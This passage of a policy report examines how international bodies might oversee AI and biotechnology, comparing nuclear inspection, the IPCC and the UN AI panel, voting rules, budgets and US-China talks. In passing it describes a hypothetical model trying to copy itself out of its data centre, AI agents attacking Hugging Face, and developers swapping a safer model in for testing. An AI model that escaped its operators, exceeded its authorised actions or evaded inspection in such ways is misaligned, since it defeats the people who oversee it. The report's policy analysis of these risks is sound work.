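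**A scarce input** makes accounting possible. For AI, the closest thing to plutonium is the advanced chip. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose controlling chips for this reason. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues note two limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. And anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it, which is impossible with plutonium.

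The threshold for AI would also keep falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued and came entirely from better methods, a model that needs 20,000 chips today would need 2,000 in two years and 200 in four. An agency that counted only large clusters of chips would soon miss models as capable as those it was set up to monitor.

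Biotechnology has no equivalent of a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb. A few germs can grow into a large stock within days, so a laboratory could divert a sample without changing its inventory. Unusually large orders of growth medium helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme, but a group that wanted to start a pandemic would need much less, because the germs would multiply in the people they infected.

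Finding facilities that inspectors can count is a smaller problem for AI, at least while the most capable models need huge data centres. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was if it concentrates on hardware and researchers develop the methods in advance. Wasil and colleagues mention one such method, chips that would alert an international authority if they detected unauthorised code. These could serve some of the same purposes as the IAEA's seals and cameras, although someone would have to make sure the owners could not tamper with them. An AI agency could face secret data centres, as the IAEA faced undeclared plants in Iraq, so it would need something like the Additional Protocol from the start.

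A biotechnology division could list the high-containment laboratories, but not every ordinary laboratory that could grow a dangerous germ. The United States raised this objection in 2001 to a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

Above all, AI lacks a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. Even nuclear inspectors do not always have one, because the NPT allows countries to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and Iran used this to defend a programme that brought it close to a bomb. A single AI training run could produce a model that helps design both medicines and poisons. Hatz cites work by Hickey, who draws on a Cold War missile treaty to argue that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. That could work for a system built for one military task, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose model.

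Governments could make the line between permitted and prohibited work clearer by banning an activity for everyone except one authorised body. Baruch proposed this for atomic energy. Applied to AI, it would make any unauthorised training run above a certain size a breach in itself. The authorised body would need to understand the technology as well as anyone. Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic research for this reason, but a UN body would struggle to lead AI research against companies with far more money.

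The Biological Weapons Convention clearly forbids germ weapons and permits research for peaceful or protective purposes. But inspectors would often have to judge a scientist's purpose, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

The **benefits of joining** persuade countries to accept inspectors. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, so a chemical company loses business if its government stays out. Hatz describes a similar proposal for AI, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that did not take part.

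Sharing a technology can also spread its dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that an international body that distributed advanced AI would face the same problem. The body could reduce the risk by running the models on its own computers and offering access to them without handing over copies. This might attract poorer countries, but the United States and China already have the technology and would need a different reason to join, such as the chance to inspect each other.

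For biotechnology, the obvious rewards are vaccines and laboratory equipment, but the stalled Pandemic Agreement suggests governments would argue for years over how much to share.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Critics point out that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead its development, and that AI changes faster than international institutions do. Some add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that nuclear rivals have a reason to accept limits because, once a country is certain it can retaliate against a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

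Governments also have no shared experience of the danger. They negotiated over the Baruch Plan less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and still failed to agree. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed many governments, but it killed nobody, and governments disagree about how serious the larger threat is.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ. It provides ideas such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because serious people once considered similar ones. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is little help to anyone who wants to copy the IAEA. Baker's reply is more useful to them because it gives the conditions under which inspection might work. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), concludes from the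 Baruch Plan that enforcing particular rules may be much more feasible than creating one powerful monopoly.

Targeted enforcement would differ between the divisions of a combined office. An AI treaty could start with chip sales, the largest data centres and tamper-proof logs, while a biological treaty could start with DNA orders and the highest-containment laboratories. Each group of inspectors would probably need its own treaty.

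Political conditions might also have to change first. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it locks in one country's lead, which is how the Soviet Union saw Baruch's proposal. In their view, the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech, and by then five countries had nuclear weapons.

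## Scientific panels, from climate to AI

Governments give up much less to a scientific panel than to an inspection agency, because a panel mostly studies published research and has no right to enter laboratories. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked this way since 1988, and the UN now has a panel for AI too. No comparable panel covers engineered disease. A combined office would need scientific advice on all three threats, so its founders would have to decide whether one panel could provide it.

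### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December. It had 195 member governments until President Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026. For each full assessment, several hundred volunteer authors read the published studies and judge how strong the evidence is, but the IPCC does no research of its own. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and how people can adapt, and ways to cut emissions.

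Governments approve the outline of a report before anyone writes it. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who drew on more than 14,000 publications and had to answer about 78,000 comments.

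Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays in only if no delegate keeps objecting to it. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, some delegates objected to figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. The figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report.

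This procedure gives the summaries unusual authority, because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in the climate talks. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, and the Marshall Islands, which could lose much of their land to the sea, have both accepted as unequivocal that humans have warmed the planet.

The main drawback is how long the reports take. A full cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and the last one took nearly eight. The 2021 report could use only papers that journals had accepted by January of that year, so the physical science in the final synthesis of March 2023 was more than two years old. Such a delay does little harm in climate science, because the planet warms by only a fraction of a degree each decade. But approval is also getting harder. By late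 2025 governments had still not agreed on a timetable for the next reports. Some wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others said scientists in poorer countries needed more time.

Consensus can also leave out the worst cases, which matter most to an office on existential threats. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range excluded any future speedup in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC thought scientists understood it too poorly to quantify. The IPCC stated the omission clearly, but a reader who looked only at the range could easily have taken 59 cm for the worst case.

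### Whether assessments lead to action

Several IPCC assessments came shortly before major climate treaties. The first appeared in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention, and the second in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol. The fifth was completed in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. The timing does not prove that the reports caused the treaties, since the fourth assessment, in 2007, came before the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009.

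The IPCC's clearest influence has been on the details of climate policy. Governments use its methods to calculate the emissions they report under the Paris Agreement. In 2015 they asked it to study what limiting warming to 1.5°C would take. It reported in 2018 that the world's carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050, and many governments, including those of Britain and the European Union, then wrote that date into law. Even so, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. They might well have been higher without the IPCC, but agreement on the science was not enough to bring them down.

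Scientific advice has achieved more under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, than on climate change. The treaty's expert panels report at least every four years, and governments have phased out nearly all the gases that it first set out to control. Only a few companies made those gases, and they could sell substitutes instead. Cutting carbon dioxide means changing how almost everyone gets energy. AI, like the ozone-depleting gases, has few producers, but a company that held back its most capable model could not be sure of earning as much from a substitute. A panel's warnings about AI might therefore have little effect unless governments penalized companies for ignoring them.

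### The UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's panel on AI began as a recommendation from the advisory body that Guterres set up in October 2023. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. It made seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks
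- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also volunteer information about serious AI incidents
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to help countries develop expertise
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for sharing data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to tie the other work together

The advisory body did not recommend an international AI agency, but it thought governments might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

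In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes the bargaining in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say over its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not settle the details, so they agreed on a vague text that did not explain how the panel would make its rules.

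More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint Guterres's chosen candidates for three years. China voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless has two American and two Chinese members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from their governments.

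The panel may describe the evidence but not recommend policy, and the resolution excludes military AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the Assembly also left military questions out of the meeting that launched the Dialogue in September 2025. An AI division under the Council would therefore need another source of advice on weapons. The panel applies the military exclusion to biology too, so it would not assess how AI might help a state's germ weapons programme.

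### What they had produced by December 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need good evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and growing evidence that such systems sometimes break their instructions. It also found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists don't yet have a good understanding of how large this risk is.

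The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after people and organisations had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group that put building countries' AI expertise first, while most other groups put safety first. That difference matters because, as Natorski argues, governments still make the decisions in AI diplomacy, however many companies and campaigners take part.

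The meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance, in the words of Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The call is not binding, and few governments would object to it. In September the two ambassadors who had chaired the Dialogue published a summary acknowledging that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

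The next meeting will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task because they must also hold talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about their priorities. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), these will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. By November 2026 the panel had also begun publishing short briefs on particular subjects. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue appears to have led any government to make a new commitment.

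### Speed, independence and access to data

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reports | Several hundred volunteers for each assessment | 40 experts with three-year terms |
| Main report | Every six to seven years | Every year, with shorter briefs in between |
| Outside review | Two rounds, with tens of thousands of comments | Wider consultation planned after the first report |
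| Governments' role | Approve the outline and every line of the summary | Appoint the members but, by the panel's account, do not control the text |
| Main evidence | Published research, much of it based on open data | Published research and whatever developers disclose |
| Conflicts of interest | Confidential declarations, reviewed by a committee | No members' declarations in the first report |

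AI changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable. The AI panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. Over a seven-year cycle, it would grow more than 4,000-fold, if the trend could last that long.

Even an annual report can quickly fall behind events. Ten days after the panel published its findings, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. The panel's general warning about agents that break their instructions proved accurate, but governments wanted to know what had happened and whether it could happen again. The panel's short briefs could answer these questions sooner, although Oweke points out that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

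Groups outside the UN can also produce fast assessments. Bengio, one of the AI panel's two chairs, also leads a separate international report on AI safety, which began after a British summit in November 2023. An interim version appeared six months later and a full one in January 2025, with advice from representatives of 30 countries, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. The UN panel covers some of the same topics, but the whole Assembly appointed its members, which gives it a better claim to speak to countries that were not at the British summit.

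The AI panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is, but may be less independent of industry. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder) without saying how much each gave or on what conditions. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they want it to publish its members' interests and have a committee that can exclude people from work where they have a conflict of interest.

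The AI panel had existed for only a few months when Tucker and colleagues criticised it. The IPCC did not adopt a conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, after critics exposed a serious mistake in its 2007 assessment, the claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The AI panel could adopt clear rules before its next report, without waiting for a similar embarrassment.

Making the panel independent of the UN has also been hard. Oweke writes that, because of rivalry between UN agencies, governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the panel's secretariat. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. This is less of a problem because the staff who help draft the panel's reports come from the UN University and answer to the panel on their content.

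The AI panel's greatest weakness is its lack of access to unpublished data. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Exxon's scientists made accurate projections of global warming, many of which the company did not publish. The IPCC could reach similar conclusions without them because other researchers could measure the air and build their own climate models. Outside researchers cannot build a frontier AI model to check a developer's claims. The panel acknowledges that government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share, and the panel itself has no power to demand more. Members who work for AI companies may know about unpublished results, but their employers would presumably not let them share these.

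Tucker and colleagues add that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products but relies heavily on such tests to describe what AI can do. The panel could ask Britain's AI Security Institute or the European Union's AI Office for evidence, as both can see more than outsiders can. But they too must protect companies' secrets, and a summary that nobody else could check would be less convincing.

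### One panel or several?

A single panel would be most useful for questions that involve more than one field. The AI panel's uncertainty about biological weapons is an example. AI researchers can test whether a model gives correct advice about making a germ, but biologists can better judge whether the advice would help someone succeed in a laboratory.

One panel could also describe all three threats in the same terms. IPCC authors call an outcome "likely" when its chance is at least 66%, and "very likely" when it is at least 90%. If AI experts used "likely" for anything above 50%, the head of a combined office could not safely compare their findings with the IPCC's. A shared scale would help, though probabilities for unprecedented events would still depend heavily on the authors' judgement.

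The working methods would be much harder to combine, partly because the threats develop at different speeds. A biotechnology team would have to keep some findings secret, because a detailed ranking of the ways to make a disease more dangerous could help someone do it. Governments expect to approve the IPCC's summaries, but richer governments fought to keep similar influence out of the AI panel. If the three subjects shared one procedure, either the AI reports would take longer or the climate reports would lose the government approval that gives them much of their authority.

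A panel with separate working groups might avoid this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group of the AI panel publish a report and an update every year, as well as special reports when needed. A panel covering climate, AI and biotechnology could let each group keep its own timetable and rules. But the groups would then be separate panels in most respects, and the climate group would largely repeat the IPCC's work. The proposed panel on global catastrophic risks would have a similar overlap.

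Governments have so far preferred separate panels. They have created one for biodiversity (IPBES) and another for chemicals and pollution, and in 2024 the General Assembly set up a panel to study the effects of nuclear war. Separate panels can still work together. In December 2020 the IPCC and IPBES brought 50 experts to an online workshop on the links between climate change and the loss of species. The experts published their report six months later, and governments did not have to approve it line by line.

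A combined office would therefore do better to draw on the IPCC, the AI panel and a new biotechnology panel. Its own scientists could arrange joint studies, ask the panels to use the same scale for probabilities and look for dangers that all three had missed. Setting up the biotechnology panel should come first, because climate and AI already have panels. It could begin by studying, with the AI panel, how much AI helps people make dangerous germs. The two panels could perhaps produce a public summary and a confidential report for the few officials who need the details.

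## Votes, money and access: what states would have to agree to

Governments would have to concede much more to an office that could accuse a country or inspect its laboratories than to a scientific panel. They would first have to agree on how the office makes decisions, who pays for it and which secrets its staff may see.

### One warning under different rules

In a hypothetical case, satellite images and leaked logs lead the office's AI division to suspect that a company's newest model has twice tried to copy itself out of its data centre. The company is in country P, a permanent member of the Security Council, and P's government denies the claim. The staff want to publish a warning and open an inquiry. P sits on the office's board, which has 35 member states, the same number as the IAEA's.

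If the board works by consensus, P can block the warning by objecting. Under a softer rule, "consensus minus one", the objection of the state under discussion does not count. European governments used this rule in 1992 to suspend Yugoslavia from the organisation that became the OSCE, Europe's main security forum. The rule would fail here if one of P's allies on the board also objected.

A veto would protect a permanent member of the Security Council just as well, and that member could also use it to protect its allies. The office could then warn only about countries that no permanent member chose to defend.

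Under majority voting, P would have to win votes or abstentions. When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 11 abstained. The 19 votes were 86% of those cast, enough to meet almost any threshold that ignores abstentions, but fewer than the 24 needed for two thirds of the whole board. Governments would be more nervous of offending P than of offending Iran, so the treatment of abstentions might matter more than the choice between a half and two thirds.

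The effect of weighted voting would depend on how the weights were set. In the International Monetary Fund, votes roughly follow economic size. The United States has about 16.5% of them and can block the biggest decisions alone, because those need 85%. If votes in an AI body followed computing power, the United States would probably hold more than half. If they followed population, it would hold about 4%, and China and India about 35% between them. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. A similar rule for AI might require a majority of the states that host frontier developers, but that group is so small that P and one or two others could block anything.

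The last option is to let the head of the office publish a warning without a vote. The World Health Organization did this in April 2003, when it advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong because of SARS, a deadly new lung disease. China had played down the outbreak, and no treaty gave the WHO explicit power to issue such advice. Governments later added a similar power to the WHO's health regulations, which allow it to share what it knows with other governments if a country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough. In July 2022 the WHO's Director-General declared an international emergency over mpox, although nine of his fifteen advisers opposed it.

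The warning about P would go out under this rule, but P could retaliate afterwards. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. If abstentions had counted, 48 votes out of 98 would not have been a majority. A head with the power to issue warnings would therefore need a single fixed term and a high threshold for removal. The office would also need safeguards against its own mistakes, because a false alarm could ruin a company. Outside experts could check the evidence before a warning is issued, and P could have two days to write a reply to be published with it.

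An inquiry does not need majority support either. Under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, ten of its 57 members can appoint an expert to investigate a serious human rights problem in another member without that country's consent. In July 2022, 38 governments used it to examine repression inside Russia. Russia did not cooperate, and the expert finished her report within two months without entering the country. A similar inquiry into an uncooperative AI company would probably uncover much less, because the main evidence is the company's own records.

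| Rule | How P could stop the warning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Object | No warning |
| Consensus minus one | Find one ally | Probably no warning |
| Veto | Vote against | No warning |
| Majority of votes cast | Persuade as many members to oppose it as support it | Uncertain |
| Two thirds of the whole board | Persuade 12 of 35 members, itself included, to abstain or oppose | Probably no warning |
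| Votes weighted by computing power | Vote against, if P is the United States | No warning |
| Head decides | Threaten the head's job or the office's budget | Warning published |

The office could combine these rules, using different ones for different decisions. Its head could issue warnings, ten states could open an inquiry, and the board could vote on the budget and programme. Only an order binding a permanent member of the Security Council would have to go to the Council, where that member already has a veto.

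### What an office would cost

The figures below are rounded and are for about 2025. They cover all of each body's work, so the IAEA's total includes medicine, farming and nuclear safety as well as inspections. The inspections cost roughly €160 million.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,500 | €440 million | €176,000 |
| OPCW | About 500 | €85 million | €170,000 |
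| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 4 posts | $2 million, including members' meetings | $500,000 |
| 1540 Committee's experts | 9 posts, not all filled | $3 million | $333,000 |

Small bodies cost more per person because they spread the expense of travel, meetings and translation over fewer staff. A coordinating office would be most like the group of experts that supports the Security Council's 1540 Committee. At the same annual cost of $333,000 per person, an office with 20 staff would cost about $6.7 million a year.

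An inspecting office could have a biotechnology division the size of the OPCW, which would cost about $98 million at $1.15 to the euro. For AI, the nearest model is Britain's AI Security Institute, whose budget is about £66 million a year, or $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Fifty climate analysts at $200,000 each, close to the cost per person at the two large agencies, would add $10 million, bringing the total to $196 million.

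This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. AI companies can pay several times UN salaries. Inspections would also cost much more in a country that resisted them. UNSCOM needed $75 million to $90 million a year for Iraq alone, at 1990s prices.

If members paid by the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the largest contributors would owe these amounts:

| Country | Share | Coordinating office | Inspecting office |
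|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | $1.5 million | $43 million |
| China | 20.0% | $1.3 million | $39 million |
| Japan | 6.9% | $0.5 million | $14 million |
| Germany | 5.7% | $0.4 million | $11 million |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | $0.3 million | $8 million |
| France | 3.9% | $0.3 million | $8 million |

If the United States stayed out and the other states covered its share in proportion to their own, China's share would rise to about 26%, or $50 million for the inspecting office. China might pay that for more influence, but other governments might not want it to have such a large role.

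The sums are small for the governments concerned but not for the UN. Under the UN80 reform programme, Secretary-General Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget by $577 million, to $3.238 billion for 2026, and eliminating 2,681 posts, nearly a fifth of the total. According to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025), members then owed the organisation almost $1.6 billion, up from $760 million at the end of 2024 (UN News, 2025). The Assembly eventually approved a 2026 budget of about $3.45 billion. The inspecting office would add nearly 6% to that, and the coordinating office about 0.2%.

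An accounting rule makes the shortage worse. The UN must credit unspent money to its members, even when it underspent only because some of them had not paid. According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, Guterres told the Assembly's budget committee that the UN might have to return $600 million in 2027, perhaps 20% of its budget, and called this "a race to bankruptcy". He said that about 18% of posts were vacant because people had left and the UN could not afford to replace them, not because of any strategic decision. A new office funded from the regular budget could also lose staff for reasons unrelated to its work.

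The new office would also have to compete for money. In the original United Nations budget proposal, made before the cuts, Guterres asked for more money for the UN's digital technology office and regular funding for an envoy for future generations. According to UN News, the cuts were designed to spare programmes that directly serve the poorest countries, landlocked states and small islands. Those countries have many votes in the Assembly and would probably oppose taking money from development work to pay for AI inspectors.

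A treaty organisation could collect its own dues and avoid the UN's cash crisis, although its members could still pay late. It could also charge the industry. The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills get their money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. If ten frontier developers shared the $88 million for the AI division, each would pay about $9 million. Each company's payment should follow a fixed formula, so that no company could punish the inspectors by paying less.

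### How the office could see secrets

Governments often know more about each other's secret programmes than any UN body does, but they set conditions on how that knowledge is used. In 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents, said to come from an Iranian laptop, that described work on a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The agency questioned Iran about them for years but was not allowed to give it copies of many of them. If China gave the AI division intercepted messages about an American developer on the condition that they stay secret, the developer could reasonably object that it could not answer evidence it had never seen.

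The office could use such tips to decide where to look, but publish only findings it could support with evidence the accused could examine. This rule would stop it from publishing some true findings, but would also make it harder for a government to use the office against a rival, the way intelligence agencies exploited UNSCOM.

Companies have less to fear from checks limited to specific chemicals or DNA sequences than from open searches. When OPCW inspectors analyse a sample at a chemical plant, they can set the instrument to show only whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists, which keeps the rest of the plant's chemistry hidden. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens DNA orders in a similar way. Its software compares an encrypted order with an encrypted list of dangerous sequences, so the foundation does not see the customer's design and the supplier does not see the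 list.

For AI, inspectors could load sealed test questions onto the company's computers and take away only the scores. The company could not train its model on questions it had not seen, and the inspectors would have no copy of the model to leak. But the company could submit a safer model for testing than the one it used. To prevent this, inspectors could record the tested model's digital fingerprint and later check it against the model in use. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if the files do. Because the company would control the computers that calculated the code, inspectors would need their own tamper-proof hardware inside the data centre. Governments could require this hardware as a condition of operating, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

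Incidents need a different approach, because the office cannot ask about an incident until it learns that one happened. American aviation rewards pilots for reporting their own mistakes. Pilots send the reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system has collected around two million reports since 1976. An AI office could copy the waiver more easily than the anonymity, because there are so few frontier developers that a reader could often guess which one had written a report.

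A UN office would still depend on national law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group makes this point about the American and Chinese plan to warn each other of AI incidents. He thinks both governments would first have to make large companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He also thinks the plan would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

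In return, a developer could receive one test result that many governments accepted, instead of having to satisfy each regulator separately. It could also get early warning of attacks that other companies had already suffered. States without AI industries would get assessments they could not produce themselves. These are decent rewards for most countries and companies, but the United States would gain less because it already has good access to its own developers.

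### The United States and China

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. That seems to rule out an inspecting office. A coordinating office would not regulate anyone, but the United States also voted against the UN's AI panel, which has no power over anyone. The Assembly could create the small office over American opposition. Other countries could easily cover the missing $1.5 million, but American data would be much harder to replace.

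China offers more support for the UN, though its two plans are not entirely consistent. One would put the UN at the centre, as *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes. The report, from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argues that rules made by single countries or regions cannot control a technology that crosses borders. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors came from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking, mainly meaning American limits on chips.

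The other plan is China's own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Such a body could offer poorer countries training and technology, and would give China more control than it could expect at the UN. It could contribute to a UN office or compete with one for members and money. China does not appear to have offered under either plan to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies.

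The two governments have made more progress with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September 2026, according to CNews. At their summit in Washington that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China called them the China-US AI Dialogue.

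By mid-November the channel still lacked basic details. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, questions how a government could show that it had not ordered an attack if an AI agent from its country got into the other's critical infrastructure. A quick call would help only if the caller knew what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to discover its own part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

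*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out more demanding aims. It says China and the United States should agree what counts as a major risk, how quickly each must report one and what happens if it fails to. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. The article quotes Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who thinks California could start building trust while the federal government moves more slowly. California cannot run a military hotline, but it does regulate several of the developers concerned.

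The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then announced an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to verify the agreement, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a person had approved a strike or only watched it.

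The United States and China continued to compete throughout their talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, AsiaOne reports. The two governments planned another round of AI talks for 27 November, and their presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports.

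### A new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor. Under the Charter, the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation, and each permanent member can veto a candidate. After ten secret straw polls, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes of encouragement, but two permanent members had discouraged her, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, but only one permanent member had discouraged her.

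Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, knows more than his rivals about running an inspection agency, but three permanent members of the Security Council voted to discourage his candidacy for Secretary-General. Members do not give reasons on their ballots, and his agency's part in the dispute over Iran is only one possible explanation. Still, a candidate who promised an office that could issue warnings about the permanent members would be seeking the support of those same governments.

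Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree on a candidate. Diplomats have speculated that a senior official could act as caretaker. A caretaker with a shrinking budget would be unlikely to start anything new, even a small team that needed no vote. A confirmed successor could set up such a team in the first months of 2027, but would probably prefer to take on a political fight with more certain benefits.

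### A UN office or an agreement among a few states

Governments that host frontier AI could act without waiting for the rest of the UN. Small groups can move faster. In May 2003 the United States proposed that countries cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and eleven governments had agreed on principles by September. The UN's AI panel published its first findings nearly two years after an advisory body recommended creating it, even though governments had asked it only to describe the evidence. But speed also depends on the parties wanting the same thing. Two months after their summit, the United States and China had not publicly defined an incident.

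An AI agreement between the United States and China could cover most of what matters if it also included the few places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It would do much less about freely available models. An agreement outside the UN could include Taiwan, which already belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

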